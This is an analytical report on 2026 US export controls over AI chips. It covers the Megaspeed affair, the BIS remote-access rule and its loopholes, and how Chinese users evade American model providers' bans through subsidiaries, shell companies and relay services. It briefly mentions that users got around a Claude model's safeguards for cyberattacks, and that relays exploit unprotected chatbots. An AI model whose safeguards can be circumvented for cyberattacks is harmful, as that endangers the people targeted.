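According to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, official company filings show that Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations under an agreement dated 18 June 2024. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. It gave Apex a legal claim on the equipment, as a lender would want, but a register of pledges does not record where machines are or who logs in to them.

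Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have used Apex to provide billions of dollars for Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper's claims call for caution because it stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. The deposits and the pledge make its account of the money more believable, but they do not show that anything illegal happened, since a customer may pay for a lawful service in advance and ask for security in return.

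### Moonshot and ByteDance

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused the company, in a post, of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Only the first would clearly have broken US law at the time. The official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, and no evidence was published with the accusation, so it does not establish how Moonshot trained the model.

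A few days later, BIS enforcement officials began compiling one list of countries from which smugglers moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies rented chips.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. This is the best evidence that the company relies on foreign computing power. Insiders can know a company's plans long before any document becomes public, but readers cannot check their claims or motives. For instance, both Moonshot's backers and supporters of a US rule might want the rule to look damaging. The estimate also does not show how many chips Moonshot rents or from whom.

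ByteDance's capacity abroad is harder still to measure. Faisal lists it and Alibaba among the customers of the Southeast Asian data centers in the *New York Times* analysis, but doesn't say how many chips it uses. Malaysia's trade minister said in June 2024 that ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit in an AI center in the country. Even an exact count of its chips there wouldn't show how much computing power goes to training Chinese models, because the same chips may also recommend videos to TikTok's hundreds of millions of users outside China.

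Tencent has been more open. After the US restricted remote access in November 2026, the company's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China had less advanced computing power to work with, regardless of when they had started "leasing or building capacities outside of China", Chan reported. Lau's remark is stronger evidence than an anonymous one because executives of listed companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. It suggests that the practice was common among large Chinese developers.

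### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to chips in overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

The share is sensitive to errors in either number. If the analysts missed some smuggled chips and some of Huawei's output, and the true amount at home was three units instead of two, the share abroad would drop from a third to a quarter. They could just as easily have undercounted the computing power rented abroad, because neoclouds rarely publish their customers' names and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. The estimate is also a projection made a month before the new US rule, so it is a better guide to where the market was heading than to what will happen now.

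According to Faisal, the *New York Times* found that at least 29 of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers. This is also about a third, but it is a share of the region's large data centers, so it measures something different. The count treats a site where a Chinese company rents one room the same as one that Alibaba fills, and it leaves out hidden customers.

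A third approach is to add up known orders. Speedmatrix's 70,000 or so chips include about 18,000 GB300s, each with roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Together, the chips ordered have the computing power of nearly 100,000 H100s. Licensed sales had supplied the Chinese mainland with 30,000 to 100,000 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. If Speedmatrix received everything it ordered and rented most of it to Chinese customers, one neocloud provided about as much computing power as the top of that range. Both conditions are uncertain, but even if only half the machines arrived, the rental market as a whole was probably a larger source of advanced chips than legal imports.

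### The Megaspeed affair

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US investigators wanted to know whether the company had only rented chips to Chinese customers or had also sent some to China.

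The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, unusually, described the investigation of Megaspeed in public. Commerce opened it in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges and did not say how many chips were involved, as 黃 (2026) noted in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

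The "no sell" list may not have stopped server makers from supplying Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023. Aivres may never have delivered them. Nvidia now says that it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to the company.

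On 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies. They now need a license for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS presumes it will refuse. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion but does not claim that anyone has proved their involvement, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

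Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. This is the most direct evidence that restricted chips reached a place connected with the affair. It suggests that somebody diverted the chips, since the United States has not allowed Blackwell sales to China. Huang's link to the data center does not establish that they came from Megaspeed.

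Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to his resignation as Nvidia's chief executive. The *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected her of being a Chinese agent, recruited in part to influence Nvidia to make its best chips more available to Chinese companies. Beijing called the claim a smear, and Reuters could not verify it. Nvidia's board announced on 8 November that it would investigate the relationship, and at first stood by him. Three days later, the *Times* reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him. He resigned the next day (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*).

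The affair also caused a dispute within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. According to Tang, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The administration issued its rule on remote access four days after the resignation.

Jensen Huang was out of office for only 11 days. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the day of the blacklisting, after a unanimous board vote. The board said senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Independent directors are still investigating, and the board has set up a committee to oversee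 export controls.

Being blacklisted does not disable the chips Speedmatrix already has, but the company still needs a building and electricity to run them. DayOne Data Centers, a large operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix on 3 December, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

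## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

US export law controls goods, including when an owner sends them on to another country or hands them to somebody else in the same country. When a neocloud in Malaysia rents its chips to engineers in Beijing, the chips stay in Malaysia and the neocloud still owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore treated such rentals as a service outside its regulations, a position it took in 2009 and confirmed in 2014.

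In 2009, companies mostly rented ordinary servers for websites and databases, so the gap hardly mattered. By 2023, a Chinese developer could rent thousands of AI chips and get nearly all the benefits of owning them.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have given the government information without stopping any rentals. It also would have covered only American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so a Chinese developer could have avoided it by renting from an independent neocloud in Singapore. The department had not finalized it when President Biden left office a year later.

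The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address remote access by controlling chip exports in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a license for advanced chips sent almost anywhere in the world, and for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. If every shipment to Malaysia needed a license, for example, BIS could set conditions on who may use the chips after they arrive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply (Hogan Lovells, 2025), but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

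On the same day, BIS published a much narrower policy statement. It warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train models for a Chinese company, and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier would rarely know that about a customer like Alibaba or Moonshot, so ordinary commercial training continued. But the statement also treated a change in what a data center does with its chips as a transfer of those chips, even if nobody moves them. BIS used this legal idea again 18 months later.

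Congress tried a more direct approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to a chip much as it controls the chip's export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

BIS went ahead without the bill. It issued a 132-page rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It published the text on 16 November 2026, during the Megaspeed affair, and the rule took effect three days later. Because this is an interim final rule, BIS can still revise it, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

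### What the rule requires

The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout to mean AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but an "advanced SI semiconductor" in the rule can be an H100, a chip from 2022. In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it uses the new term because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

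The rule creates two license requirements. The first, called here the remote-access license, depends on who will use the data center and applies worldwide. The second, called the country license, depends on the country where the chips are going.

A company needs a remote-access license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a neocloud cannot avoid it by renting to a middleman that serves a Beijing lab. It also applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology.

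In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and a court can infer knowledge when a company ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The rule also requires chip sellers and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A distributor that never asks a new Singapore neocloud who its customers are would therefore have a weak defense.

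"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures the computing power of an individual chip, and the rule adds it up across all the chips the Chinese side has access to. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers". These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among five linked buildings in Johor.

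The control can also apply long after a sale. Suppose a neocloud in Norway bought 5,000 chips for European customers and signs a contract with a Chinese developer two years later. The chips do not move, but under US export rules a change of use can count as a transfer, which lets BIS regulate a service through its power over goods. The owner or operator of the data center therefore needs a license before the new service goes over the limit, even if it bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

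If a company knows that a server is going to a data center covered by the new rule, it cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with no more than 25 percent controlled American content. BIS instead looks at the American chips inside the server.

BIS will review applications for remote-access licenses case by case, which gives a neocloud an advantage over its own customer. If ByteDance applies to buy H200s for a data center in Singapore, it faces a presumption of denial, but an independent neocloud that applies for a license to buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance gets a case-by-case review.

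Data centers that already provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which puts their next order of chips at risk. That risk is hard to accept for a neocloud that plans to expand, but it matters less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

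The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which needs a great deal of computing power for TikTok's users outside China. It is also hard to supervise, because chips that select videos in the evening can train a language model overnight without the neocloud noticing.

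The country license covers shipments to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The exemption for buyers with an American parent company depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not remove the need for a remote-access license, so an American cloud company in Johor still has to count its Chinese customers.

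| Buyer of new B300 chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers | Yes, a country license |
| Malaysian neocloud with Chinese customers above the limit | Yes, for both reasons |
| Norwegian neocloud with Chinese customers above the limit | Yes, a remote-access license |
| Norwegian neocloud with Chinese customers below the limit | No |
| American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, if the seller files its reports |
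| Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary | Yes, under the headquarters test of 2023 |

The rule seems to leave out data centers in the United States. A chip that an American cloud company installs in Virginia is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country, so the remote-access license does not appear to stop the company from renting that chip to a Chinese developer. The 2024 proposal on customers' identity would have given the government information about such rentals, but it never became final.

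Together, the two licenses replace the much wider AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has formally repealed. The repeal ended an unenforced requirement to get a license for shipments to countries such as Norway and Poland. It also removed the control-list entry for the parameters of closed models. BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which it needs to regulate chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

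### How much computing power the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them have a combined TPP of just under 12 million. At top speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform 758 × 989 trillion operations a second, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Training runs are much slower than this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed, they perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

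At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 386 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's parameters, takes more than ten years.

The limit allows fewer of the newer, faster chips. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 15 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers. TPP multiplies trillions of operations a second by the bit length and uses the highest result, which for the GB300 is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The limit is therefore 200 chips. A customer can rent two full racks of 72 chips, or 144 in total, but a third rack would bring the total to 216 and exceed the limit.

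| | 758 H100s | 200 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a day, 16-bit | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Operations a day, 8-bit | 5.2 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²² |
| Time for 10²⁵ operations, 16-bit | 386 days | 579 days |
| Time for 10²⁵ operations, 8-bit | 193 days | 289 days |
| Time for 10²⁶ operations, 8-bit | 5.3 years | 7.9 years |

All these figures are based on chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. The limit is stricter on the newer chip for training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because much of the chip's TPP comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which such training cannot use. A developer that managed to do all its training with 4-bit numbers could complete 10²⁵ operations on 200 GB300s in a little over three months.

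The limit rules out the largest training runs but still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 H100s. Those chips could also run 250 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, or adapt an existing model to new tasks. By contrast, the single order for about 18,000 H200s that Megaspeed's subsidiary seems to have placed for Alibaba is about 24 times the limit.

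The limit depends on how many chips a customer can use, not on how long it uses them. Renting 7,580 H100s for 39 days provides about as much computation as renting 758 for 386 days, but only the shorter rental needs a license. This makes some sense, since a developer competing with American companies cannot wait a year for each model.

It is unclear whether the limit on computing power applies to each of a data center's Chinese customers separately or to all of them combined. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to "an entity" headquartered in China and in others to "companies". Among law firms, Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, a neocloud could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese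 companies without a license, but if it counts them together, the second customer would take the neocloud over the limit.

The rule's purpose gives some support to both readings. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, and ten small customers with 700 chips each cannot easily do that. But ten customers that claim to be unrelated may all be working for the same developer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address both the limit and the counting method in their comments. A cautious data center operator will count its Chinese customers together until BIS clarifies which method applies.

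The rule's limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, so a huge data center with a few hundred chips set aside for them stays below it. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the "low threshold covers almost any AI data center". This is right about sites built for a large Chinese developer, but too broad for the industry as a whole.

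### How sellers and data centers responded

Nvidia had begun to restrict this business before BIS acted. It required neoclouds to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese companies, but only for new contracts. Its sales staff passed on the condition verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* article with five unnamed sources. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. A neocloud with enough other customers could meet the condition and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Alibaba.

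After the rule came out, some sellers told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This goes much further than the rule, which allows a neocloud to have small Chinese customers without a remote-access license. But a seller that accepts such a neocloud has to find out how much computing power those customers use, who owns them and whether any sites are linked. Refusing is cheaper than making these checks when there are plenty of other buyers.

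Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment. The lists could help it show that it looked into its customers' business, but they could also help it ration scarce chips, so export law may not be the only reason it asks for them.

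Data centers that had counted on Chinese customers began looking for new ones. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, says neoclouds across Asia have spare capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US". On his company's index, renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November, down 7 percent from the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

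The fall in price is weak evidence about the rule's effect. Jain said that prices had already been falling in October, weeks before BIS published anything. A B300 also still cost 58 percent more to rent than a year earlier, when the price was $4.55. Jain also has a commercial interest, since an exchange benefits when sellers need help finding buyers.

Other signs suggest that chips are still scarce. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites Taiwanese reporting that new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that she expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. If American and European customers take over the unwanted capacity, neoclouds may lose little from the rule beyond the cost of changing customers.

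Sellers have also offered thousands of Nvidia B300s for resale since the rule took effect. The president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI equipment, told CNBC that one seller had named the rule as the reason. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) describes these offers in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* and adds that Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The number of chips sold could be much smaller than the number offered, because some offers may not lead to sales and several brokers may list the same machines.

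The change may be harder for data center owners in Southeast Asia than for those in the United States. In Southeast Asia, 16 percent of data centers are self-built, compared with 48 percent in the United States, where large technology companies build much of the capacity for their own use. A company with its own search engine or chatbot can use an empty building itself, but an owner that depends on tenants must find new ones while repaying its loans. Banks have begun to ask such borrowers who uses their chips and to request proof that they comply with the rule.

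Alibaba and Tencent both warned that the curbs could hurt their AI businesses. These warnings deserve some weight because listed companies have a motive to reassure their shareholders, although Chinese companies also have a motive to complain about a rule they want Washington to withdraw.

### Ways around the rule, and how well they might work

A developer could split its work by renting 700 H100s from each of ten neoclouds in different countries, which would keep each neocloud below the limit. This would not work well for training a large model from scratch, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between countries are far slower than links inside a building. Other work is easier to divide, especially serving customers. In the part of training where a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, separate sites can generate the attempts and send back only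 the results.

BIS can argue that ten sites working on one model are "linked data centers". This is convincing when one company owns the sites and has connected them, but less so when ten unrelated neoclouds each rent out some machines and only the customer's own software connects them. The neoclouds may not know about each other, and without knowledge there is no violation. Splitting the work across providers therefore seems a realistic way to get computing power for serving models and for part of training, though it requires more contracts and more engineering.

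Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness. The test depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Singapore company owned by a Singapore citizen passes, even if it resells every hour of computing power to a developer in Beijing. That resale is indirect access, so the neocloud breaks the rule if it knows about the resale. But the neocloud may not know, because the customer can look like any local company that pays its bills.

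Some customers would still be hard to hide. A start-up with no products and no well-known investors that wants 10,000 chips for three years is likely to be asked where its money comes from. A false company also has more people to deceive because of Nvidia's customer lists and the banks' questions. Disguise will probably work better for orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips than for the very large orders that Alibaba is said to have placed.

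Critics also doubt that BIS can enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article from a little-known outlet, questions both the bureau's capacity and the cost of compliance. The concern about capacity is old. In 2024 BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The new rule adds license applications from five more countries and requires the bureau to judge what happens inside data centers, which is harder than checking a shipping document. BIS also did not write the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

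BIS can arguably leave much of the checking to the companies it regulates. Large data centers are few, expensive and easy to find, and most of their operators will want more chips from Nvidia. A neocloud that lies to Nvidia risks losing its place in the queue for chips, and a seller that ignores obvious signs risks prosecution. The sellers' refusals in November suggest that this pressure works while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with demand, sellers would have more reason to accept questionable customers, and BIS would need more inspectors of its own.

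The rule could also shift some demand from legal rentals to smuggled chips. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's gray market in late November. If such a server holds eight chips, each costs about $425,000, compared with roughly $50,000 through normal channels. The figure is the top of a range of asking prices, so typical deals may be much cheaper. Even so, the gap gives smugglers a strong incentive, and the thousands of B300s now for resale in Asia could supply them. The country license is meant to stop this trade in Southeast Asia, but it doesn't cover buyers in countries where no license applies.

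BIS and some companies also disagree about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" on this point. The operators of those data centers relied on published advice that the regulations did not cover providing computing power. They can also cite BIS's May 2026 guidance that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

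BIS can argue that a rental resembling a purchase already required a license under the headquarters test of 2023, because the neocloud was the buyer only on paper. The argument is much weaker for a neocloud that rented a tenth of its chips to a Chinese developer by the month. To continue the service after 17 February, both kinds of neocloud have to apply for a license, which means describing their Chinese customers to an agency that may regard some of the earlier business as illegal.

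## Using American models from China: company bans and how they are evaded

A company that uses an American model over the internet doesn't need its own AI chips, and usually doesn't need a US license. The bans on using these models from China come mainly from the companies that own them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have different rules.

### Bans by location and by ownership

OpenAI's ban depends on location. It warns that "accessing or offering access" to its services outside the countries and territories it supports can get an account blocked or suspended, so the rule applies to resellers as well as users. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

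Google's restriction also depends on location, but a developer who can't get a Gemini model through one Google product may be able to get it through another. Google lists the places where developers can use the Gemini API and AI Studio, a website for trying out its models. It suggests that developers elsewhere try Vertex AI, part of its cloud business.

Anthropic restricts access by both location and ownership. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers and the users of their products to follow its list of supported regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that Anthropic's September 2025 ban on companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, directly or indirectly, also covers Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the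 intelligence services wherever it operates, a risk that a location ban does not address.

The ownership ban leaves some room for interpretation. Anthropic's notice bars companies whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, and gives majority ownership as one example. If a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Dubai holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm there, the Beijing company's share of the software firm is only 36 percent. But it can outvote the other owners at both levels, so the software firm is probably barred. A Singapore start-up owned by Chinese citizens who live there is a harder case, because the notice refers to owners that are companies and does not mention individuals.

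### What US law says

No US law generally bars a person in China from sending questions to a hosted model and reading the answers. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) incorrectly states that the US government bars people and companies in China from using tools like Claude and ChatGPT.

Users of a hosted model never receive its parameters or code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that such remote access is not an export. Companies have widely relied on BIS's published opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access requires licenses for supplying chips.

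The one exception lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce acted after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

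Lawyers doubted Commerce had the power to do this. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it also shut out Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that letting a foreigner use something inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory can learn a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes work backward from ordinary software to its source code, but the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

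Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the White House and State Department, was less skeptical. Before seeing the letter, he said there were probably ways to regulate API access under export law, though it was unclear how Commerce had done it (Schneider, 2026, *Emergency Pod*).

Some legal limits remain. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a weapons component. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* calls this a largely neglected problem. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to give access to anyone excluded by US export law or sanctions, in a clause separate from its regional ban. Anthropic would have much less need for the regional ban if the law already excluded everyone in China.

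A user who breaks a regional ban usually breaks a contract. Anthropic's terms let it suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the ban, but ending the contract for a breach takes 30 days' notice. The terms also limit most damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suing a reseller that used a false name would rarely be worthwhile, so Anthropic's main remedy is to close the account.

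Some resellers also commit crimes, such as paying with stolen credit cards, which is fraud regardless of export law. Two common descriptions of the trade are therefore too broad. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and two co-authors, 2026) introduces it as illegal sales to China, though it describes the bans themselves as company rules. *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, claims that the usual ways around Anthropic's bans break no country's law.

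### How users in China get access

Press reports in mid-2026 named ByteDance and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, among the Chinese firms that had got around Anthropic's restrictions. According to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026), the firms used overseas entities, cloud services and virtual private networks, which send a user's traffic through another country.

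In the simplest arrangement that 凤凰网 describes, an employee opens a personal account abroad and the employer pays for it. A larger company can have its Singapore subsidiary buy business accounts, which engineers in China use through the company's internal network, so the requests seem to Anthropic to come from Singapore.

Anthropic's location ban already excluded those engineers, but to enforce it, Anthropic had to find out where each of them worked. Under the ownership ban, it only has to find out who owns the subsidiary, which company registers often list.

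The subsidiary can also buy access through another company's cloud. Microsoft, for example, offers Claude on its Azure cloud. Customers there deal with Microsoft, so Anthropic has to rely at least partly on Microsoft's checks. Cloud companies have not always followed model companies' regional limits. When OpenAI cut off its API in unsupported places in 2024, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to customers in Hong Kong, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Microsoft directed customers in mainland China to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet.

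Some resellers have also set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). Such a company may have no Chinese parent on paper, so it can pass an ownership check that a ByteDance subsidiary would fail.

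People without an overseas employer mostly use relays. A relay's operator collects many accounts registered abroad, gives each customer a key to the relay and sends the customers' questions through those accounts. The AI company sees the relay's address and the name on the account, but not the customer's address or name.

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* (2026) found that relays sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Part of the discount can come from splitting a fixed-price subscription among several customers. According to Willison (2026), a software developer, operators also use free trials, stolen credit cards and other companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* adds that some operators secretly substitute another model for Claude, and some collect customers' questions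 and the answers they receive to sell as training data.

A customer may therefore pay for Claude and get something weaker, while the operator keeps a copy of the customer's code. 凤凰网 says the largest Chinese companies rarely use relays because they fear such leaks. China's Ministry of State Security also warned developers about relays in June 2026, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

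The relays' low prices make it hard to tell how much of the demand comes from the bans. Willison lists buyers' motives as getting cheap tokens, avoiding regional limits and sometimes collecting data for distillation. A Chinese programmer who could legally buy Claude at full price might still choose a relay that charged a tenth as much.

### Measuring the relays

The most detailed count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a threat intelligence company. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the total later passed 80,000. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so closing those at one or two companies would leave most of them running.

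Of the first 10,867 relays, 99.5 percent ran one of two related software packages that anyone can download. This suggests that the scan was good at finding relays that use common software. It would probably miss a private relay that a large developer had built for its own engineers, so the count is better evidence about the open market than about companies like Alibaba.

The number of relays is also a poor guide to the number of users, because one operator can run hundreds of servers and some may have no customers. The market did not necessarily grow sevenfold when the relay count rose from 10,867 to 80,000, because the researchers also had more time to find relays that already existed.

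Team Cymru examined a cluster of relays hosted in the United States and found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 of them. Over eight days in late August 2026, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Uploads averaged roughly 440 megabytes per address per day, far more than a person could type, though many workers in an office may share one address.

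Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers said this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the questions or answers, so could not confirm distillation or any other particular use.

Ordinary programming could produce a similar ratio of uploads to downloads. Each time a coding assistant asks the model for the next step, it typically sends the conversation so far and the relevant files. If it sends 100,000 tokens and gets back 1,500, it uploads about 67 times as much text as it downloads. At four bytes per token, that request is 400 kilobytes. The 17 relays each uploaded about 600 megabytes a day on average, or about 1,500 requests of that size. Either a modest group of programmers using coding assistants or a program collecting worked examples for training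 could generate this much traffic.

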